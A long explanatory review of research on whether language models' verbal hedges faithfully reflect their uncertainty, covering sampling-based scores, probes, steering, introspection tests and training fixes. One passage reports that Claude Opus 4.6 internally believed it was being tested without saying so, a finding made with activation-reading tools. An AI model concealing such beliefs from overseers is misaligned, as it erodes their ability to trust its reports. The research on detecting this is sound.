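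Harder questions didn't reliably produce worse scores. Models scored about the same on SimpleQA, which its makers designed to be hard for GPT-4, as on much easier factual questions. With the best prompts, 13 of the models got their highest or joint highest score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-comprehension tasks. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its cMFG ranged from −0.61 for the second stage of Tulu 3 8B to 0.52 for the smallest Qwen model.

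Some of the lowest scores look like faults in the measurement. Without instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, where the model judges whether a given answer contains a made-up claim. An unhedged answer can score 0 only if every new answer contradicts it, which would be strange throughout a dataset of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o mini's average excluding HaluEval would be 0.50, the score a model that never hedges should get.

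Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, using statements from a collection of 12,800 that the website PolitiFact had checked. They then compared the model's certainty in its verdicts with how assertive its explanations sounded. Certainty and assertiveness were only weakly related, whether people or a model rated the assertiveness. The explanations were most overassertive when the model's certainty was low.

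### Does a model have its own meaning for each hedge?

All the scores so far are based on the assumption that "probably" should mean what people take it to mean. Liu and Cohan dropped that assumption and asked whether each model uses its hedges consistently, even if with its own meanings, which a reader could learn. They tested 13 models, from the small Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

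For each dataset, they defined a hedge's private meaning as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it. If "perhaps" appeared in sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, its private meaning would be 0.9. In practice, they required at least ten such sentences. They treated the absence of a hedge as another marker with its own average. The 11 datasets ranged from obscure facts to school science and common misconceptions.

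The figures for Qwen3 32B show what they found:

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

(The numbers are the model's average confidence in sentences containing the hedge. SciQ consists of multiple-choice science questions.)

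The order is sensible in most columns, with "probably" near the top and "possibly" at or near the bottom. But the model's confidence depended more on the task than on the word it used. When it wrote "possibly" about a science question, it was on average much more confident than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure film. A reader who had learned what the model's hedges meant on one subject would misjudge its confidence on the other.

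To measure how well a hedge's usual confidence level holds for new answers, Liu and Cohan took the model's average confidence when it used each hedge on one set of questions and compared it with the model's confidence in new sentences that used the same hedge. Suppose Qwen3 32B writes "probably" in a new PopQA answer, and its confidence is 0.5. Its average for "probably" on PopQA is 0.66, which is off by 0.16, while its average on SciQ is 0.96, which is off by 0.46.

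| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets | Rank agreement | Rank agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
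| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Errors were modest for every model within a dataset but grew on other datasets, more than doubling for GPT-5. According to the paper's text, larger models in a family consistently had smaller errors. On other datasets, that is true of Qwen and Llama but not of GPT-5, whose error was larger than GPT-5 mini's and equal to that of GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three.

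Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors are less impressive than they look, because its hedges all have nearly the same average, so it matters little which one a reader looks up. Liu and Cohan measured how much the averages differ with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the hedges' averages divided by their mean. The newest Gemini models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, distinguished least between hedges, both at 0.08. The paper's text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29 across models, but its table puts these two and GPT-5, at 0.16, below that range.

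Whether the other values are low depends on what they are compared with. In the University of Illinois survey, people read eight phrases, from "about even" to "almost certain", as meaning 50 per cent or more. The survey medians for these phrases have a coefficient of variation of about 0.19, so a person who used the phrases exactly as the medians indicate would fall in the middle of the models' range. The comparison is loose because the models used a different set of hedges, including "might" and "possibly", but it weakens the claim that most models hardly distinguish between hedges. There is stronger evidence that the meanings of hedges shift between tasks.

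### Hedged or not hedged

The last two columns of the table concern the order of a model's hedges by confidence. A model whose hedges shift with the task might still keep them in the same order, so that "probably" always signals more confidence than "might". Liu and Cohan ranked each model's markers by average confidence on every dataset and calculated the rank correlation between pairs of datasets. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.68 or more.

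Most of that agreement came from the sentences without a hedge. When the researchers removed these, agreement fell for 11 models. For Qwen3 32B it dropped from 0.88 to 0.27, and for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. The clearest exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B, where agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and Qwen3 1.7B, where it barely changed, at 0.78.

A single marker can have this much influence because the lists are short. If a model has three hedges whose order completely reverses between two datasets, while unhedged sentences rank first in both, the rank correlation is 0.2 with the unhedged sentences and −1 without them. Hedges with nearly equal averages can also swap places by chance, which would lower the agreement even if the model used them fairly consistently.

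Most of these models tend to be less confident when they hedge than when they don't, so their hedges carry some information. But the choice between "probably", "likely" and "might" adds little that a reader could rely on across subjects.

The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. Liu and Cohan describe it as asking for hedges when the model is uncertain, but it has no such condition. Under the prompt, the model must convey its uncertainty by "precisely hedging your answer" and provide only the hedged answer. A model may therefore add a hedge just to comply, even when its uncertainty is low. For example, Qwen3 32B wrote that the gas in fizzy drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, though it never contradicted that answer. Hedges like this raise the average consistency of answers for different hedging words and bring those averages closer together, especially on easy questions.

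The prompt also allowed at most one hedge per sentence, and the researchers discarded sentences with more. This limit matters less, because three models they tested without it mostly averaged between 1.0 and 1.4 hedges per sentence. But it does exclude phrases that combine two hedges, such as "I think it's probably".

Two other choices add noise. The list of markers included "often", but in a GPT-5 answer that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, the word describes how frequently something happens, not how sure the model is. The judge also compared whole sentences, hedge included, with the new answers, whereas earlier studies removed the hedge first. "It might be Pinter" doesn't strictly contradict "it might be van Warmerdam", so a weak hedge may have made some answers look more consistent than they were.

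### How the sampling is set up

Confidence estimated from repeated answers depends on the sampling settings. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the same model gives them about 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. Liu and Cohan used a temperature of 1 for most models and the developer's recommended settings for the Qwen3 family, so their comparisons between families weren't made under quite the same conditions.

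Liu and colleagues got their 20 extra answers with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing texts at random. In a random sample, an answer with a probability of 0.95 turns up about 19 times in 20. Beam search is a questionable choice because it keeps a list of different texts, so an unlikely answer can take up as many places as the most likely one. On a multiple-choice question, a model that was nearly certain of one letter could seem to contradict itself most of the time. This may explain why some models scored far below 0.5 on such questions, such as Tulu 3 70B's 0.13 on MMLU's exam questions.

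No sampling method can distinguish a model that knows an answer from one that repeats it out of habit. A model that knows nothing about a film may name the same famous screenwriter every time, and a method that counts contradictions would rate it fully confident, as it would the invented model Firm. Counting answers can't establish whether the repeated answer expresses confidence in any deeper sense or just the lack of an alternative.

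### How well the judge reads hedges

The judge does well at the first of its two tasks, counting contradictions. In 2024, confidence scores based on its counts correlated at 0.97 with scores based on labels by Yona and colleagues. In a later check by Liu and Cohan, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched human labels 98 per cent of the time.

Rating decisiveness is harder. Liu and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared the judge's ratings with the average human reading of each hedge. The correlation was 0.67, but only 0.21 with the rating method Yona and colleagues used in 2024. Yona and colleagues had found that their judge's average rating for each hedge generally agreed with human readings, but its ratings of the same hedge may have varied a lot between sentences. The finding that models didn't hedge at all without instructions is safe because it doesn't depend on precise ratings,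 but the 2024 scores for hedged answers are less certain.

In a second test, on 800 texts that 14 people had rated for Ghafouri and colleagues, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings. Individual raters' correlations with the average rating centred on about 0.7, so the judge was about as close to the typical reader as another reader would be. Newer judges were no better, and GPT-5's correlation was only 0.55. But the texts were mostly arguments and online comments, and the raters scored how assertive they sounded rather than how probable they made a claim seem. For example, "There is exactly a 10 per cent chance of rain" sounds assertive but makes rain seem improbable.

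The judge's prompt contains this confusion too. One of its rated examples begins "There's little chance that anyone other than" and then names a film's director. The sentence means that this person almost certainly directed the film, yet its rating is 0.129, about what people give "little chance" on its own.

Liu and Cohan report that the judge's average ratings for 16 common hedges were within 0.08 of the survey medians. But the rated examples included four of those hedges, with values close to the medians, so the test partly measured whether the judge could copy them.

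### Other measures of confidence

The scores can change substantially when researchers replace repeated sampling with another estimate of confidence. Liu and colleagues compared four estimates on PopQA with four models. For GPT-4o mini without instructions to hedge, cMFG was 0.50 with repeated sampling, 0.53 with a measure based on the probability of the whole answer, 0.48 with the probability the model assigned to its answer being true, and 0.02 with a measure based on percentages the model stated in 20 separate replies. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the corresponding scores were 0.52, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.05.

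Part of this spread may come from the ten confidence groups, since a model that states 90 per cent or more almost every time leaves most of them empty. Liu and colleagues took the low scores as a reason to keep using repeated sampling in their main experiments. But poor agreement with the wording isn't evidence that a measure of confidence is wrong, because the experiments are meant to test whether the wording matches the model's confidence. Gani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in reasoning models, whose wording followed token probabilities much more closely than it followed repeated answers.

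## Evidence from inside the model

Repeated sampling can show that a model's wording doesn't match how consistent its answers are, but not why. The model may have no usable estimate of its own uncertainty, or it may have one that has little effect on its wording. Researchers can look for such an estimate in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and change.

### Reading and changing activations

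For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands long. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these activations, such as whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers fit the formula to activations from many questions with known outcomes, then test it on new questions.

Researchers steer a model by changing its activations. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and the lists averaged (3, 1) before hedged answers and (1, 1) before firm ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. Researchers call this a direction. If a new question produces (1.5, 2), adding four times the direction changes the activations to (5.5, 2), and the model computes its answer from those new values. If its answers then contain more hedges,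 the direction influences hedging and isn't merely correlated with it.

### A direction for hedging

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction of this kind in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They prompted the models to express uncertainty while answering factual questions, and a larger model scored each answer's verbal uncertainty, defined as one minus its decisiveness. They took the questions with the most and least hedged answers, recorded the activations at the last token of each question, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at each layer.

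From the middle layers onwards, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters. Adding the direction made all three models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction extracted from TriviaQA questions also worked on two other question sets. A language model had both picked the examples and graded the results, so the researchers checked their findings by extracting the direction in a second way.

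Steering changes how firmly a model speaks without adding any information about the question, so a model's tone can fail to match its uncertainty. But steering may break a link that normally holds, so the weak correlation between the two before any steering is better evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy averaged 0.34. It was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and only 0.05 on PopQA.

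Refusals probably make the connection look weaker than it is. If a model says "I don't know" every time, its verbal uncertainty is high, but its semantic entropy is low because all the replies mean the same thing. Llama refused 43 per cent of the PopQA questions. But refusals can't fully explain the weak correlation, because Mistral 7B refused only 6 per cent of the Natural Questions items and its correlation there was 0.24.

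The direction may also control more than tone, since *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests that it could be part of a more general signal of whether the model is on the right track.

### What it costs to add the missing hedges

Ji and colleagues used the direction to repair answers that a detector had flagged as likely errors. They scaled semantic entropy to run from 0 to 1, subtracted the verbal uncertainty, and steered the model towards hedging in proportion to the gap. If the entropy was 0.8 and the verbal uncertainty 0.1, for example, the gap was 0.7 and they steered strongly. If the verbal uncertainty was already higher than the entropy, they didn't steer, so the method can't remove unnecessary hedges.

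| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after | Refusals | Correct answers | Correlation with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 0.60 → 0.76 |

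(Averages over three sets of questions, before and after steering. All columns except the last are percentages of replies.)

For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per cent of replies, while refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 per cent. Only 3.4 points of the 10.1-point fall became hedged errors. The other 6.7 points, plus a 2.1-point fall in correct answers, account for the whole rise in refusals. The repair therefore worked mostly by making this model decline to answer, although Ji and colleagues wanted it to express finer degrees of doubt. This may be because the most "uncertain" examples included refusals, so the direction represents "I don't know" as well as "probably".

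Part of the improvement was also unrelated to hedging. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B in random directions instead, confident errors still fell to about 28 per cent. Disturbing the model when it is likely to be wrong seems to help a little whatever the direction, but the hedging direction helped more than twice as much.

### How a model produces a confidence rating

Most other work on model internals studies the confidence ratings that models give when asked, because ratings are easier to score than hedges. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model computes its rating. It could do so only when asked, or it could assess every answer automatically and retrieve the result later.

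The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where the researchers work. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request to choose a confidence class such as "almost certain". A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the request that follows. Steering at the line break nevertheless raised or lowered the rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

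The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the second question and its answer stayed the same. In another test, they stopped the final colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21 per cent of the ratings, while blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10 per cent, no more than a control did. The model had apparently stored its assessment at the line break before it was asked for a rating.

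This assessment reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10 per cent of the variation in the ratings, whereas activations at the line break explained 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, the ratings were slightly worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

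Probe results need careful interpretation, because probes in this experiment could decode the model's confidence at several positions where steering had no effect on the rating. A probe can therefore detect information that the model doesn't use, at least not at that position. Because the answers contained no hedges, the experiment also doesn't show whether an ordinary "probably" draws on the stored assessment.

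Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two models with 3 billion parameters to find the parts that inflate their confidence ratings. When a model had answered wrongly, they replaced its answer in the prompt with the right one and compared the ratings it gave the two answers. They concentrated on cases where the right answer got a much lower rating than the model's own mistake. Less than 0.6 per cent of the connections accounted for about three quarters of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and later layers.

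Changing ten of these components reduced the calibration error on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama 3.2 3B. But Llama's ratings may simply have become low and nearly identical, like those of the invented model Uniform. Its Brier score after the change was 0.161. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 20 per cent and was right 20 per cent of the time would have a Brier score of 0.16 and no calibration error.

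### Stated percentages, token probabilities and probes

Small models often contain more information about their likely errors than their stated confidence percentages convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time. Their percentages barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but probes on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. The entropy of the models' token probabilities also did much better than the percentages.

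This gap may exist before post-training. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports on a classical Chinese language model with 318 million parameters and no post-training. An internal signal of uncertainty grew stronger throughout training, but the model never expressed it in its text. Larger models may behave differently.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain information about their own accuracy but fail to report it. They had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though it read the activations before the model began to answer. A second probe predicted the confidence percentage that the model would state if asked.

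The two probes relied on almost entirely different patterns. The cosine similarity between their directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles, and −1 means opposite. Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents how likely it is to be correct separately from how confident it says it is.

That inference is plausible, but the measurement doesn't fully support it. Two directions can be at right angles while the readings along them rise and fall together, just as height and weight have perpendicular axes on a graph even though tall people tend to be heavier. The similarity also depends on the method, and it reached 0.26 when Miao and Ungar found the directions by subtracting averages instead.

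It fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. But their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave its rating.

To repair this, they used the first probe to estimate the model's accuracy on each question, then steered the stated percentage towards that estimate. The table shows the calibration error on maths problems.

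| Model | Token probability of the answer | Stated percentage | Stated percentage after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

(Errors are in percentage points. Lower is better.)

Token probabilities did far worse than stated percentages here, whereas in Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test they were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two studies used different measures, but the task probably matters too. In the maths test, models were prompted to show their work before answering. By the time a model writes its final answer, the working has almost completely determined it, so the token probability can be close to 1 even if the working is wrong.

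The repair also makes the stated percentages match the model's accuracy rather than its internal confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer all 50 times, the probe's target is zero, even though the model is fully confident as measured by sampling consistency. Miao and Ungar use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with accuracy, so their results are about factual calibration.

Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that the information a model needs to recognise an error is often missing from its activations, rather than present but unexpressed. They point out that probes for truth tend to work poorly on kinds of questions they weren't trained on, and that models have high internal confidence in some of their errors. In their simulation of a model that withholds doubtful answers, even a signal with an AUROC of 0.85 made it withhold about 28 per cent of its correct answers, and this loss became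 negligible only at 0.95 or above.

The two positions are compatible if each applies to different errors. A probe can detect that a maths problem is hard and that the model will probably get it wrong. There is much less for it to detect when the model has firmly learned a false birthplace. Better readout of the model's internal state could fix the hedges on errors like the maths one, but an unhedged answer about the birthplace already reflects the model's internal confidence.

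### Tests of introspection

A model could learn to hedge in some of the right places without consulting its own state, by copying human habits such as writing "I think" about obscure films. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard for self-reports. A report must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output. The model must also recognize the state internally before putting it into words, a condition Lindsey's experiments could test only indirectly.

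Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, could experiment on the activations of its Claude models. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations while prompting the model to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. The next step was to add the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

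Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected word about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. The released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing. In one failed trial, the injected word was "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then remarked that the ocean was calm. None of the models without post-training detected injections more often than they falsely reported them.

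The success rate depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected word. These experiments show that a model's report can depend on its internal state. But they tested only injected words, and a model that can sometimes detect an injected word such as "dust" might still be unable to report its uncertainty about a date.

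Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested uncertainty more directly, without self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, with the aim of getting as many right answers as possible for the team. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions that are hard for it.

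Ackerman compared these choices with the model's earlier answers to the same questions. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length, the correlation between having answered correctly before and choosing to answer was never higher than 0.3. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman could also use the entropy of the original answer, which gave correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

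Visible signs of difficulty in a question were often at least as good as the model's own uncertainty at predicting whether the model would pass on the question. Many of these signs were misleading. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. If hedging works in a similar way, "I'm not sure" may sometimes mean only that the question looks like one people find hard.

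A model's disposition also affects whether it acts on its uncertainty. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too little, which Ackerman suspects is a result of post-training. A model that delegates or hedges too little could still have a good sense of its own uncertainty.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested whether models could anticipate their own answers. A model saw a question again with a message that its previous answer, which it could not see, was wrong. To avoid repeating itself, it had to work out what it would have said. In comparison runs, the message said only that the answer had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best they closed about half of the gap to perfect performance. For three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman ruled out random guessing, deliberately implausible answers and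 added noise as explanations on both sets of questions tested. The ability to anticipate answers matters for faithful hedging because sampling consistency measures what a model would say if asked again.

### Translating activations into text

Probes detect only what researchers have trained them to detect. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so they could in principle reveal a doubt that nobody had thought to test for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

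Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A similar gap between internal state and wording would make hedges unfaithful, though this belief was about the model's situation and not about a factual answer. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

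A related tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. They present the work as preliminary.

Anthropic has made such tools a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is a poorer guide to what happens inside them. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly.

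Researchers would need to check written descriptions of activations before using them to judge hedges. The component that writes them starts out as a copy of the model under study and may word things the same way. If it described the model as "probably" undecided between two screenwriters, researchers would still want to ask the model the question twenty times to see how much its answers varied.

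## Experiments that prompt or train models to hedge faithfully

A model may have a usable internal signal of its uncertainty and still sound certain. Researchers have traced this partly to the way developers train and grade assistants. They have tried to fix it with better prompts, further training and automatic rewriting.

### Why assistants sound sure

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5 per cent of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. The researchers then tried 48 other prompts, 40 of which asked the models to express certainty or doubt. With these prompts, the models used phrases like "I'm certain" in 20 per cent of answers and phrases like "I'm not sure" in 14 per cent. Only 53 per cent of the answers that sounded certain were right.

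The paper attributes the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage of post-training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models that had not gone through this stage used more uncertain phrases than certain ones, while models that had gone through it did the opposite.

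Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model on replies to questions about capital cities. The replies were only opening phrases, such as "I think it's", so the scores could not have depended on whether the answer was right. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The evidence that human raters dislike hedges is weaker. In the comparisons used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. The difference is small, and dislike of hedging may not fully explain it. Writers hedge more when they know less, so the hedged texts may have contained worse answers.

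*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) avoids this problem by adding hedges to existing answers without changing their content. Five language models then judged the answers against reference answers. Developers often use such judges because they are cheaper than people.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, no hedge | Correct answers accepted, hedge added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 |
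| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 |

(Percentages of 844 correct answers from GPT-4.)

Four of the five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers contained a hedge. A judge could have mistaken some of the stronger hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", for refusals. In another test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who relied on this judge would wrongly conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo was the better model.

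Hedges hardly affected the human judges in the same study, who correctly judged 87.3 per cent of unhedged answers and 87.0 per cent of hedged ones. This is consistent with the finding about human raters, because these judges had the reference answer and only had to check for a match. A rater who doesn't know the answer may well prefer the text that sounds surer.

Post-training may also weaken the connection between a model's wording and its confidence. Liu and colleagues found the correlation in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but not in the Instruct version. Qwen2.5 7B, however, had hardly any correlation even before post-training.

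Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests encourage overconfidence too. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. They propose telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for errors. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the deduction is 3 points, so the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average.

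This argument explains why models guess, but not why they state their guesses without hedges. "Probably 1912" gets the same score as "1912" when answers are marked only right or wrong. Hedging lowers the score only if the grader penalizes it, as most of the model judges did.

### Better prompts

MetaFaith, a prompting method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires no access to a model's internals. A strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is given a "master prompt" and writes instructions for the model that will answer the questions. The most successful instructions describe the answering model as highly aware of its own confidence and give examples of hedges. The user adds the instructions to that model's system prompt, along with a simple request to express uncertainty.

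Over ten datasets, the method improved average faithfulness by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and up to 0.24 compared with the simple request. The paper reports a relative gain of up to 61 per cent. Accuracy stayed about the same. Twelve other strategies, including personas, promised rewards and step-by-step instructions, had improved on the simple request by at most 0.08 on average over three sets of factual questions.

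The researchers also removed the description of self-awareness and kept the advice on hedging. The table shows the results on PopQA for instructions written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Simple request | Hedging advice only | Hedging advice and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

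For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the hedging advice. Telling a model that it was self-aware added between 0.03 and 0.07. It is unclear how much of the gain came from hedging the answers the model was uncertain about, because a model that wrote "about even" every time could score 0.75.

Human raters preferred MetaFaith's answers to those produced by a simple request for uncertainty in 83 per cent of comparisons. This shows that they found the wording more appealing, which is useful, but a well-phrased hedge can still be attached to the wrong answer.

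### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models on their own answers after adding suitable hedges. They call the method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It requires a set of questions but not the correct answers, and it works as follows:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A second program compares each answer with the other nine. The share that don't contradict it is the model's confidence in that answer.
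3. A table converts the confidence into one of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain".
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer, or a template adds a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

Suppose seven of ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other three each name a different person. Each Woody Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, so its confidence is 0.67 and it is labeled "likely". Each of the other three agrees with none, so its confidence is 0 and it is labeled "impossible".

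After training on 5,654 PopQA questions, OLMo 2 13B scored 0.78 for faithfulness on new ones, compared with 0.58 for the original model when prompted to express uncertainty. The trained model also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Tulu 3 8B improved less, from 0.59 to 0.71. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence worked less well, and for Tulu it did no better than prompting.

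The training reduced OLMo's accuracy from 23.6 to 21.9 per cent on PopQA and from 44.7 to 41.4 per cent on Natural Questions. Producing both versions of the training data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning one model took about 2.5 hours on a single high-end GPU. The trained model can hedge without answering each question many times.

A model could also become more faithful by changing its answers, for example by repeating one answer every time and never hedging it. Eikema and colleagues therefore checked whether training had changed the model's answers. They drew 20 answers to each question before and after training and compared how often each distinct answer appeared. The differences were only a little larger than those between two batches from the original model.

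The hedges are sometimes odd. On PopQA, the trained OLMo model labelled 34 per cent of its answers "impossible" and another 20 per cent "almost impossible". One sampled answer was that it is "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*. Most readers would take that as a denial, not a guess. If a model's answers are spread evenly over 20 names, each name has a 5 per cent share. A person that unsure would say "I don't know" rather than call each name impossible. The formula rewards the denial because it is applied to one answer at a time.

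The scores also depend partly on telling the judge what the hedges mean. When the researchers trained a model with nine new phrases, including "maybe" and "good chance", they also put those phrases into the judge's examples. Faithfulness was 0.80, so the model could learn either set of phrases, but human readers would not have had the examples.

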